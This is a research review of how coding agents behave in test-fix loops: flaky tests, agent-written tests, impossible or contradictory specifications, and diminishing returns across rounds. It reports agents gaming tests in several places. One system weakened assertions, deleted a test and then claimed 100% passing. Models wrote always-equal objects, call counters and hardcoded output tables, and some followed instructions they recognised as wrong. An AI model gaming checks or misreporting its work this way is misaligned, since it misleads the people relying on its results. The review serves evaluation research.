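Published rates differ enormously, partly because companies measure different things. TestDino's *Flaky Test Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), a compilation by a testing-tool vendor, repeats Google's 2016 figures, in which about 1.5% of test runs were flaky and 16% of tests were affected. If every test in a suite of 100 had that 1.5% rate, the suite would run clean 22% of the time. Ayende, a developer of the database RavenDB, reports a far lower rate in *Putting Claude up against our test suite*, with only ten to twenty sporadic failures a week in tens of millions of test runs a month, or fewer than one in 100,000. Somebody still has to investigate each failure, and in almost all cases the fault is in the test.

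Other companies report what share of their failures are caused by flaky tests. According to TestDino, flaky tests at Atlassian caused 15% of the failures in Jira's backend code and 21% of the failed builds on the frontend's main branch in 2025. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) cites an older, much higher figure from Google, where flakiness caused 84% of the cases in which a test went from pass to fail after a change was merged.

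Part of that gap probably exists because merged code has usually passed its tests already, so few of its failures are real. The same applies within a test-fix loop. Early on, the code is broken and most failures are real. Once the code is correct, every remaining failure is false, so flaky tests are most misleading when the agent should stop.

GitHub's *Reducing flaky builds by 18x* (2020) reports that the share of commits with at least one failed build due to a flaky test fell from 1 in 11 to 1 in 200 after the company introduced a system for managing such tests.

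### What rerunning gains and hides

The usual remedy is to rerun any failing test and count it as passed if it passes the second time. In the example with 1,000 tests, a given test has a one-in-a-million chance of failing falsely twice in a row, so the chance of an apparently clean result rises from 37% to 99.9%. Reruns can take a lot of computing time. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests* (Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the software company SAP uses 500 hours of computing a day on them for a single product's main branch.

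Reruns also hide real but intermittent bugs. If a bug makes a test fail in 10% of runs, a single run catches it 10% of the time, but if a pass on the rerun cancels the failure, that falls to 1%. Requiring two passes would catch it 19% of the time, but would also double the number of false alarms. A harness can avoid part of this trade-off by recording "failed, then passed" as a separate result, so that the agent leaves the code alone and a person can investigate the test later. Keleher, in *its broken not flaky*, argues that teams that simply rerun until everything passes end up with less and less reliable suites, because nobody learns about new problems.

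Rare failures also make it hard to tell when a flaky test is fixed. In thoughtbot's *AI's "overnight" solution for our flaky tests took two weeks to adopt*, a developer had Claude repair a group of flaky tests. Batches of five runs were enough at first, when errors appeared in 20% of runs, but the batches had to grow to 10, 50 and then 100 runs as the remaining errors became rarer. A test that still fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 runs in a row. Even 1,000 clean runs show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, and a suite of 1,000 tests that each fail at that rate would run clean only 5% of the time.

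### Recognising and repairing flaky tests

Reading a test's code would be a quicker way to recognise flakiness than running the test repeatedly, but language models did this poorly in one study. Berndt, Kessel and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code*, gave three models the code of thousands of Java tests and asked which were flaky. On a correlation scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best results were 0.27 on one collection of tests and 0.17 on the other. In the second collection, where 3% of the tests were flaky, the best set-up found about half of the flaky ones, but nine out of ten tests it flagged were stable. An agent that dismissed failures on this basis would ignore many real bugs.

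The models, including GPT-4o, are well behind current ones, but part of the problem is missing information. Two human reviewers looked at 50 known flaky tests and judged that many could not be recognised as flaky from the test alone. In one, a helper function defined elsewhere changed a shared counter. Gültekin and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the earlier study, found that published detectors had scored well largely because of flaws in the benchmarks and in how researchers used them. Once these flaws were removed, two of the detectors did no better on developer-confirmed flaky tests than a rule that always gives the more common answer. The team also examined 86 tests of whole applications that had passed and failed on the same version of the code, and could identify the cause from the test code and log for only 42%. A coding agent has an advantage here because it can open the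 helper function and run the test again.

Repairing flaky tests has gone better, though it takes a lot of computing. FlakyGuard runs a suspect test 1,000 times to reproduce the failure, records which functions the program calls, and has a model select the relevant ones and propose a fix. The repaired test then has to pass another 1,000 runs. Over six months, the tool attempted 1,115 flaky tests at Uber. It reproduced the failure in 798 and produced fixes for 380. Developers accepted 197 of those fixes, or 18% of the tests attempted. The tool ran on models from early 2025 or before, so a version with current models would probably do better.

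Developers often rejected a fix because it avoided the underlying problem. For the test with the background update, a model given only the test code first tried to remove the check. It then relaxed the check to allow the update to happen once or not at all. This stopped the flakiness, but the test would no longer fail if the update never happened.

### A system that repaired its own tests

Developers at Uber could reject such fixes, but Lee's system had no human reviewer. It explored a company's web application, wrote browser tests for it and repaired the tests that failed. It did not change the application's code, so the study provides little direct evidence about agents that repair programs.

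Lee collected 300 consecutive reports over 126 days. They cover 636 test case executions, 204 of which passed. Lee sorted the reports into ten scenario families, or groups of related tests, and counted a family as converged if all its remaining tests eventually passed.

| Scenario family | Reports | Most retries | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic interaction | 11 | 1 | Converged |
| Advanced features | 34 | 5 | Counted as converged, with a weakened assertion |
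| Tab/refresh | 28 | 4 | Converged |
| Accessibility | 6 | 0 | Passed at the first attempt |
| Detail/refresh | 40 | 6 | Converged |
| Selection/navigation | 45 | 7 | Counted as converged, with a deleted test |
| Status transitions | 11 | 1 | Converged |
| Tab/errors | 6 | 0 | Did not converge |
| Details/refresh (early) | 6 | 0 | Did not converge |
| Code-generation collapse | 113 | 16 | Did not converge, no runnable test |

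The system converged on seven of ten families, a rate of 70%. But in the advanced-features family, it passed by weakening the check for the value 5, as described earlier. In the selection/navigation family, it deleted one of the two test cases at the seventh retry and then reported that 100% of the tests had passed. Counting these two families as failures lowers the rate to 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 81% because there are only ten families.

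The three families that did not converge are weak evidence that repair loops continue without success. Two of them record no retries, so no repair loop took place. The third consists of 113 consecutive reports in which the system planned tests but never produced a runnable one. The system retried up to 16 times per cycle without any test results to learn from. These reports make up 38% of the total, but they look like one long breakdown in the software around the model.

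That leaves six families in which the system repaired runnable tests. All six ended with every remaining test passing, but in two the system achieved this by weakening or deleting a test. In this small sample, the main danger was false convergence.

The average number of repairs is also uncertain. The abstract gives a mean of 4.4 iterations to convergence, but the results table and the conclusion give 3.4. The seven families counted as converged averaged 3.4 retries. Counting each family's first attempt as well would raise the mean to 4.4, which may explain the abstract's figure.

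The environment probably caused many of the repairs. Navigation or environment timeouts appear in 120 of the 300 reports. A page can hardly time out if no test runs, so it is probably better to count only the 187 reports with a runnable test, which makes the share about 64%. Lee argues that rerunning a test gives the agent too little information when the environment is unstable, because a failed run looks much the same whether the test is wrong or the page was slow.

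### Tests that the agent wrote itself

Often no existing test covers the bug, so a coding agent writes one. If the agent has misunderstood the bug, the test and the fix can share the misunderstanding. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that fails only on an empty list. An agent that overlooks this may repair the function for ordinary lists, test it on ordinary lists and stop without fixing the original bug.

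Cheng and colleagues measured how reliable agent-written tests are. Google's agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, made 20 attempts at each of 120 real bugs and had to write both a fix and a test. To the agent, a test looks good if it fails on the buggy code and passes on the agent's own fix. The researchers also ran each test on a human developer's fix. In the runs that the agent finished by itself, only 44% to 53% of the good-looking tests passed on the developer's fix, depending on whether the agent was told to write the test first, told to write the fix first, or given no order. The others rejected a correct fix, and some of them may have been brittle because they relied on details that the developer had handled differently from the agent.

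A good-looking test is still useful evidence. When the agent could choose the order, 44% of the patches that came with a good-looking test passed the held-out test, compared with 18% of all its patches. But that means most of the patches with a good-looking test were still wrong. In some of the failed runs, the agent had revised its test until a broken fix passed.

An agent can also copy a bug into a test. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), which covers 240 projects, found signs that agents take the expected results from the existing code, though the evidence comes from the reasoning of a single model. If a function returns a wrong total, a test written this way will check for that wrong total and fail when a later agent corrects the function.

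It is less clear whether agents also write flakier tests than people do. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai et al., 2026) counted code patterns that often go with flakiness, such as fixed delays, random numbers and file access. It found 0.41 per file in agents' tests and 0.30 in people's. But opening a file counts as one of these patterns, and most tests that do so are stable.

Tao and colleagues ran the closest thing to an experiment on how bad tests affect a repair loop. They used the same repair agent throughout, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, and varied only the source of its tests. A separate agent wrote one set of tests per task, and the harness used that set only if it failed on the original code. The repair agent could then make up to five revisions but could not change the tests. The middle column shows how often the test writer produced a valid test, meaning one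 that failed on the original code and passed on the reference fix.

| Source of the tests | Valid tests | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | – | 61.2% |
| Same Qwen model, untrained | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen model trained to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| The benchmark's own tests | Valid by design | 69.4% |

With the untrained model's tests, the agent did extra work and solved fewer tasks than with no tests. Test feedback began to help once the share of valid tests reached some point between 22% and 62%. The agent was allowed to submit a patch that failed a test if it thought the test was wrong, but it evidently didn't do so often enough to prevent the drop in solved tasks.

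These bad tests were consistently wrong, though, and no published experiment appears to have injected random false failures into an agent's test-fix loop at a known rate. *SpecForge* (2026) argues formally that mixing noisy failures with informative ones makes a successful revision less likely, but it assumes that noise lowers the chance of success. The false alarms that Cuadron and Gupta sent were only messages, with no failing test for the agent to rerun. Random failures could do less harm than consistently wrong tests, because one rerun will usually expose them. But if the agent edits the code before rerunning the test, the test will probably pass regardless of what the agent changed, and the agent may keep a bad edit, which could make random failures more harmful.

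## What happens when the specification is missing or contradicts itself?

A flaky or brittle test can reject correct code, but when the specification (the written request and the tests taken together) is faulty, there may be no correct code to find, or the agent may have no way to recognise it. Two tests may require results that no program can produce together, a test may contradict the written request, or the request may contain a requirement that no visible test checks.

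### Two tests that cannot both pass

Suppose the receipt program charges 5% tax on a $2.50 order. The tax is 12.5 cents, so the program must round it. One developer rounds halves up and writes a test called *up*, which expects 13 cents. Another copies the result of Python's built-in rounding function, which rounds halves to the nearest even number, and writes a test called *even*, which expects 12 cents. Both tests call the same function with the same order.

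| Rule in the code | Tax returned | *up* (expects 13) | *even* (expects 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round halves up | 13 | Passes | Fails |
| Round halves to even | 12 | Fails | Passes |
| No rounding | 12.5 | Fails | Fails |

No number equals both 12 and 13, so every version of the function fails at least one test. The repair rate α is therefore zero, and extra rounds don't help. A more capable agent may write each version faster, but it still has to break one test to fix the other.

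The failures here alternate just as they did in the earlier six-round trace, but that program had a solution. A log of alternating failures looks the same whether the agent has missed a solution or none exists, so somebody has to compare the tests themselves to find out.

A test that contradicts the request doesn't cause this cycle. If the request says to round halves up, but *even* is the only test involving half a cent, the agent can pass every test in one round by disobeying the request. If no test involves half a cent, either rule passes, and the mistake may go unnoticed until a customer finds it. Tests that contradict each other can keep a loop running indefinitely, whereas a wrong or missing test is more likely to end it early with wrong code.

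### What an agent can do about it

An agent that faces *up* and *even* can ask which rule applies. One reply would settle this, but there may be nobody to give it when an outer loop runs overnight. The agent can also report the conflict and stop, which works only if the harness accepts such a report, as Claude Code's goal check can. A harness that checks only whether the tests pass will send the agent back to work.

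Otherwise, the agent can alternate between the two rules until the budget runs out, or reach false convergence by weakening or deleting a test, as Lee's system did. An agent can also pass both rounding tests without changing them. The function could count its calls and return 13 the first time and 12 the second, or return a special object that the program treats as equal to every number. The impossibility argument doesn't rule out these tricks because it assumes that the function always returns the same ordinary number for the same order.

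### Tests made impossible on purpose

Agents have used both tricks in experiments. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) had a model alter the tests for 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems. A "one-off" change replaced the expected value in one test, so that the test contradicted the request. A "conflicting" change added a copy of a test with a different expected value, so that the two tests contradicted each other, like *up* and *even*. For SWE-bench, the researchers kept only altered tests that failed on both the original code and the reference fix.

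The agents could read and edit the tests, and they received a report of the failures after each submission. They were instructed to follow the request, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass counted as cheating.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks by cheating and 54% of the conflicting ones, compared with 50% of the conflicting ones for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. Cheating was much less common on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks. These rates count only successful cheating, so an agent that alternated between the conflicting tests until its last submission scored the same as one that reported the conflict at once.

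On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote special cases for the test inputs, recorded extra information between calls, and changed how the program compares values. In one run, GPT-5 created a class whose objects counted as equal to any string. In another, Claude Sonnet 3.7 added a call counter that changed the answer on the second call.

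The wording of the prompt made a large difference on the simpler problems. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks when the prompt asked for all tests to pass, but on only 1% with the strict prompt described above. On SWE-bench, replacing a looser prompt with the strict one lowered its cheating rate only from 66% to 54%. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but not from cheating in other ways. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but it also lowered the agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks.

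Allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate on solvable SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the average cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. At these rates, the extra submissions add more genuine solutions than cheats as long as fewer than three in eight tasks are conflicting.

Newer models still cheat, at very different rates. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found that on the LiveCodeBench version, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. None of them passed a conflicting task. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 81% of altered SWE-bench tasks. The studies used different prompts and harnesses, so we can't tell from these figures whether models are getting better or worse.

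Some passes on one-off tasks may be misunderstandings. Biyani and Dvijotham sorted 349 SWE-bench tests altered in this way and found that 51 (15%) concerned behaviour that wasn't mentioned in the request. In one, the request was about stacking matrices, but the altered test changed an entry in a matrix product from 6 to 8. Passing that test is still wrong, because the rules of multiplication determine the correct value. When nothing else determines the correct behaviour, though, an agent could reasonably treat the test as the best available evidence of what the user wants.

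### Requirements that no visible test checks

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how much a full set of passing tests can leave out. They asked agents to build 30 programs, from a reader for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The visible tests check each feature separately, while the held-out tests combine features. In the database task, for example, one visible test joins two tables and another groups rows, but a held-out test may do both in a single query. The specification requires the individual features and their combinations, and a reference program passes both sets of tests.

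The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. Most came close to passing every visible test. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points higher on visible tests than on held-out tests, depending on how the outer loop chose which version to develop further. Weaker models tended to have larger gaps.

The gap also grew with program size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code, though size explained only a small part of the variation (R² = 0.21). Giving the agents more steps did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

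In the most extreme case, Codex had to write a compiler for the C language. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The outer loop selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. So a harness that keeps the best-scoring version, normally a sensible precaution against regressions, can discard the better program.

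Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which means pursuing the score at the expense of the real goal. That seems too strong, since their own inspection found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. Because of this, one database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones.

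Ordinary bugs would also produce a gap. If a program handles each of three features correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will pass 90% of the tests of single features but only 0.9³, or 73%, of the tests that combine all three. That is a gap of 17 points without any cheating. The gap is a good measure of how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality, but it doesn't show why they overstate it.

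### Following a wrong instruction

In the impossible-test experiments, agents often followed a wrong test even though the request was correct. Models can also follow a wrong request when correct tests contradict it. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 538 short, buggy Python programs. Each program came with either a correct explanation of the bug or a confident instruction to change the wrong part of the code. The table, calculated from the paper's paired counts, shows how often one attempt produced a program that passed all its tests.

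| Model | Correct instruction | Wrong instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90% | 66% |
| GLM-5 | 87% | 56% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 74% | 58% |

When the researchers asked separately whether the wrong instruction identified the real cause, the models mostly said it didn't. Evidently, they could recognise a bad instruction and still follow it.

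The study also examined repair without outside instructions. When a model had failed to fix a program unaided, it got up to five more passes, each with the current code and a failing test. Most of the successful repairs came in the first two passes, after which progress nearly stopped. Jaiswal and colleagues argue that the remaining problems were not harder and that the model's own reasoning had become the obstacle. But the results would look much the same if the models had solved the easier problems first. The prompts contained no record of earlier attempts, so it isn't surprising that models returned to the same places and made similar changes.

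In another experiment, the researchers selected programs that a model had made worse by following a wrong instruction, then gave the model a new wrong instruction in each of up to five rounds. The model also received a failing test each round, but its chance of passing all the tests did not increase. It then had five rounds with no instructions in which to repair the damage, and most of the programs still failed.

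The runs ended too early to show that this damage is irrecoverable, as the paper calls it. The models had only five passes, and the software counted a run as unrecovered if the model hit a limit of 5,000 tokens before producing code. Most of the models ran with reasoning switched off, and when the researchers allowed more reasoning, it often used up the token limit. A harness with version history could also have avoided the repair by restoring the original program.

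### Requirements that change along the way

A specification can also contradict an earlier version of itself. *EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 26 chains of 5 to 15 requests, 227 in all. The agent keeps its code and conversation from one request to the next. After each request, tests check the new behaviour and every earlier requirement that still applies, and a failure ends the attempt.

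In one chain, the agent builds a tool for processing data files. The fifth request is to replace the tool's method of calculating checksums, which are short codes that reveal whether a file has changed. The tenth is to rename the field that stores them. An agent that adds the new field but keeps the old one has done only half of the rename.

Early in the chains, agents completed 43.2% of the requests that extended a program, 31.9% of those that corrected earlier behaviour and 25.0% of those that overturned an earlier assumption, counting the best of four attempts. The difference shrank later in the chains. A reference solution passes every request, so all of these conflicts could be resolved, but the agent had to work out which requirements still applied.

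The agent's own code was often part of the problem. Of the requests that agents failed in a chain, 57.0% were solvable when the same agent started from the reference code instead. The figure was 67.1% for requests that overturned an assumption. These percentages may be too high, because once an attempt ends, all later requests in the chain score zero.

Shen and colleagues found that the main cause of 87% to 90% of failures was that the agent had not implemented a current requirement. Outdated behaviour and regressions appeared mostly among the stronger agents, which lasted long enough to have working features that could break. The agents could not read the failures and try again, so the benchmark doesn't measure how many of these mistakes a test-fix loop would have corrected.

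### Do better specifications cure the problem?

If missing requirements cause failures, supplying them should help. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 tasks based on jobs from the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The initial request leaves out important details. The agent can question a second model, which plays the client and knows the full requirements, and must then build the software without further help. The study also tested two agents without questions and with the full requirements supplied at the start.

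| Model | No questions | After asking questions | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The percentages are the share of tasks in which the software passed every acceptance test. Giving the agent the full requirements eliminated 73% of the failures that GPT-5.6 Luna had when it asked no questions, and 69% of GLM-5.3 Flash's. More than a quarter of each model's failures remained even though no requirements were missing. The benefit is probably smaller in ordinary projects, because these tasks withhold details that an agent could hardly guess, such as the exact input and output formats.

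Agents recovered only part of the missing information by asking questions, even though the simulated client always answered and another model checked the client's replies. Among nine models that were allowed to ask, GPT-6 Astra did best and completed 67% of the tasks. Even when the client had fully explained an initially hidden requirement, agents later gave wrong answers about it 2.8% to 6.4% of the time, depending on the model.

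Improving the tests had less consistent effects than improving the requests. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on the compiler task, and barely changed on several others. The researchers suggest that the larger set of tests placed conflicting requirements on closely connected parts of the compiler.

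In the experiment with right and wrong instructions, the five models also failed to repair between 4% and 26% of the programs even when given a correct explanation of the bug. Better specifications prevent many failures, but not those that occur because the agent is unable to write the fix.

These experiments support the claim that a better specification produces more correct programs. None of them measured how many rounds it saves, so they provide little evidence about whether it shortens the loops that would have failed anyway.

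### Asking too often and giving up too soon

An agent that can ask for help may miss necessary questions or ask unnecessary ones. *CONTRA* (2026), which proposes a way to choose questions, reports that agents left to decide for themselves often miss necessary ones. ClarifyGPT, an older method, asks when several candidate programs behave differently, and it produces many unnecessary questions.

Giving agents an explicit way to stop work on an impossible task can greatly reduce cheating. In one version of their experiment, Zhong and colleagues let the agent end the run by submitting a phrase that flagged the task for a person. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The researchers describe the loss of performance on solvable tasks as relatively small.

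A separate checker can also look for conflicts before the agent starts. In Biyani and Dvijotham's checker, a model translates the request into a formal specification without seeing the tests, then translates the tests separately. Lean, a proof-checking program, verifies whether the two contradict each other. A proof of conflict means that no program can satisfy both formal versions, although either translation may be wrong. In an audit of 60 such proofs, 52 had faithful translations.

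With GPT-5.6 Sol, the checker detected 57.0% of the altered SWE-bench tasks, wrongly cleared 8.1% and gave no verdict on the rest. It raised false alarms on 6.0% of the unaltered tasks, compared with 3.4% to 12.0% for three other models. A simpler checker that took a majority vote of five model judgments had a false alarm rate of only 2.3%, but it wrongly cleared 39.8% of the altered tasks.

These alarms are more useful when conflicts are common. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks contain a conflict. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, the checker would flag about 29 of them along with 57 sound tasks, so two in three alarms would be false. If 30% of the tasks were faulty, as OpenAI estimated for the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, four in five alarms would be right. Holding back undecided tasks as well as flagged ones would catch about 92% of the conflicts but also stop roughly 24% of sound tasks before the agent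 had tried them.

Naturally occurring conflicts seem harder to detect than artificial ones. Biyani and Dvijotham collected 22 human-confirmed conflicts from recent GitHub projects. The checker flagged nine, wrongly cleared one and couldn't decide about the other twelve.

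## Does each further attempt achieve less?

In most published experiments, early rounds fix far more than later ones. Someone watching a loop can use these results to estimate whether another round will help, since they usually can't tell what kind of failure the agent is facing. If two tests contradict each other, for example, no number of rounds will make both pass, though most failures are not like that. It is less clear why later rounds fix less, but the reason determines whether a fresh start would do any better.

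### Gains per round

In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues gave five repair tools an initial attempt and up to ten repair rounds. The tools wrote code, wrote tests or translated code between programming languages. One was a simple baseline that imitates a person pasting errors into a chat, and another ran in two versions. The three models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o mini) were all cheap. The table shows the percentage by which the share of completed tasks grew in each round, averaged over the models.

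| Round | Chat baseline | INTERVENOR | CASCADE | OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in first prompt | OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in first prompt | LDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 266.7 | 6.7 | 14.3 | 4.6 | 871.4 | 31.7 |
| 2 | 92.2 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 11.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 12.7 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
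| 10 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Most of the gains came within three or four rounds, and almost none came after rounds five to seven. The 871% figure is so large because few first attempts passed, since the model had not yet seen the tests. The chat baseline still gained 12.7% in round four, so a limit of three rounds would have stopped it too early. The researchers did not repeat every configuration, and they tested no frontier models.

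These percentages compare newly fixed tasks with tasks already completed, so they are a poor guide for somebody whose tests are still failing. If a tool's completion rate rises from 90% to 90.9%, the table shows a gain of 1%, but that round fixed 9% of the remaining failures. The more useful number is the probability that the next round succeeds given that all earlier rounds failed.

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026), seven models each attempted 257 short Python problems and had up to four repair rounds, in which they saw their previous code and the error message. The percentages below, calculated from the paper's results, are the share of still-failing problems that each round fixed.

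| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 38% | 19% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49% | 22% | 28% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 8% | 4% | 3% |
| All seven models | 45% | 19% | 13% | 4% |

So the chance of success itself falls steeply, although the last column is based on very few repairs. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed one of 17 remaining problems in round four. The models also ran at temperature zero, so some runs may have got stuck in cycles, which would make the later rounds look worse than with some randomness.

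Whole new attempts at larger tasks show a similar decline. *FC-SWE* (2026) trains agents to learn from their failed attempts and lets them try again until they succeed. The trained agent solved 41.7% of its tasks at the first attempt and 52.8% within two, so the second attempt solved 19% of the remaining tasks. It solved 70.7% within eleven attempts, which works out at an average success rate of about 5% for each attempt from the third onwards. Together, those later attempts solved more than a third of the tasks still unsolved after two.

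### The Debugging Decay Index

An earlier attempt to describe this decline with a formula came from Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*. They modelled the effectiveness of debugging attempt *t* as

E(*t*) = E₀ e^(−λ*t*)

Here E₀ is the initial effectiveness and λ is the decay rate. Effectiveness halves every ln 2/λ attempts. For the model Devstral, λ was 0.64, so the formula predicts 53% of the initial effectiveness after one attempt, 28% after two and 14% after three.

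They fitted the curve to results from 18 models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, with one initial attempt and five debugging attempts. By their standard, the fit was excellent for 13 models, good for one and poor for three. The remaining model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved every problem within about two attempts, which left too few data points to fit. But a curve with two adjustable numbers will often fit half a dozen steadily falling points well. The procedure also excluded attempts that fixed nothing, which can make the decline look slower than it was.

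Adnan and Kuhn also tested fresh starts. When the formula predicted that effectiveness had fallen by 50% or 80%, the harness cleared the conversation and gave the model only the original problem. The total number of attempts stayed at six. Restarting at the 80% point increased the share of problems solved for all nine models in the results, by 3.5 percentage points on average. Restarting at the 50% point increased it by 4.0 points on average, and from 72.6% to 82.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, but two models each solved one fewer problem.

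The index is now mainly of historical interest. The models tested were mostly small and included Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. The strongest model had no failures left to fix before anyone could measure a decline, and current models would presumably do the same on these problems. The fresh-start result is still useful because it compares continuing with restarting on the same problems with the same number of attempts.

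### Why the curve can fall when nothing gets worse

An agent's chance of success may fall from round to round because the agent is getting worse, for instance because old error messages are cluttering its context. It can also fall because some failures are harder to fix than others. Suppose an agent can fix 80% of failures with probability 0.5 in every round and can never fix the other 20%. Its overall success rate falls because the failures it can't fix make up a growing share of those that remain.

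| Round | Failures left | Of these, fixable | Fixed in this round | Success chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 1,280 | 640 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 960 | 640 | 320 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 640 | 320 | 160 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 480 | 160 | 80 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 400 | 80 | 40 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 360 | 40 | 20 | 0.06 |

No failure becomes harder during these six rounds, and the agent doesn't deteriorate. Each round removes half of the fixable failures and none of the others, so the unfixable ones make up a growing share of what is left. In general, the success chance of round *t* is

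0.8 × 0.5^*t* / (0.8 × 0.5^(*t*−1) + 0.2)

A failure that remains after five rounds has an 11% chance of being fixable, compared with 80% at the start. Whenever failures differ in difficulty, the easy ones get fixed first and the average chance of fixing the rest falls, even if none of them is completely unfixable.

Sorting alone, in which repaired problems drop out and the unsolvable ones remain, can closely reproduce Arimbur's results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If 15 of the 93 problems that failed initially were beyond the model and each of the other 78 had a 75% chance of repair per round, the expected numbers of repairs over four rounds would be 58.5, 14.6, 3.7 and 0.9. The actual numbers were 59, 13, 4 and 1.

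That agreement does not prove that sorting was the cause, since the 15 and the 75% were chosen to match the results. The last column would look the same if all 1,600 failures in the table were equally hard and the agent really got worse, with its chance of fixing each one falling from 0.40 to 0.06 over six rounds. An average over tasks can't separate the two explanations, however many tasks it includes.

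### How to tell sorting from deterioration

Running the agent many times on the same task would help show whether its chance of success falls from round to round. Suppose the agent has a 0.5 probability of fixing a particular failure in each round. If that probability stays the same, about 50 of 100 runs will succeed in round one, 25 of the remaining 50 in round two, and 12 or 13 of the remaining 25 in round three. If the probability falls instead, differences between tasks can't be the reason, because every run has the same task.

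It could still fall because the runs differ. Some may start with the right diagnosis and others with a wrong one, and the wrong ones will make up most of the late rounds even if no run gets worse over time. To separate these causes, researchers could pause the unsuccessful runs after, say, round five and continue each of them in three ways:

- The original agent continues with its conversation and its edited code.
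- A new agent starts with an empty context and the same edited code.
- A new agent starts with an empty context and the original code.

If the new agent with the edited code does better than the original one, the old conversation was doing harm. If a new agent starting from the original code does better still, the edits were part of the problem. If all three do equally badly, the task is probably hard for this model. A new agent lacks anything useful the original agent had learned, so the comparison measures the net effect of the history.

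The closest published experiments cover parts of this design. Adnan and Kuhn's restarts replaced the conversation and the code together. Restarting worked better than continuing for the small models they tested, which suggests that later attempts achieved less partly for reasons other than the difficulty of the remaining problems, since a restart does not make those problems easier.

*SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma et al., 2026) compared agents that started from code edited by earlier agents with agents that started from the original code. The agents had to find and fix unreported bugs in large projects. On the five projects with the most bugs, one agent running GPT-5.6 Luna at its highest reasoning setting fixed 1.6% of the bugs. A series of ten agents, each starting from the code the previous one had left, had fixed 3.5% by the end. Ten agents that all started from the original code fixed 4.1%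 between them. Part of this small gap may come from the way the bugs were counted, because the 4.1% includes any bug fixed by at least one of the ten agents, whereas a later agent in the series could undo an earlier fix. The test also mainly measured how well agents find bugs, since giving them the bug reports raised the best model's score from about 5% to 75% on a sample of 20 projects.

There is good evidence that sorting accounts for much of the decline. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 SWE-bench tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for the failed runs. Long runs therefore often fail because hard tasks both take longer and fail more often.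 Each agent tried each task only once, so the comparison within tasks is between different agents, and it may be biased because stronger agents may take more steps.

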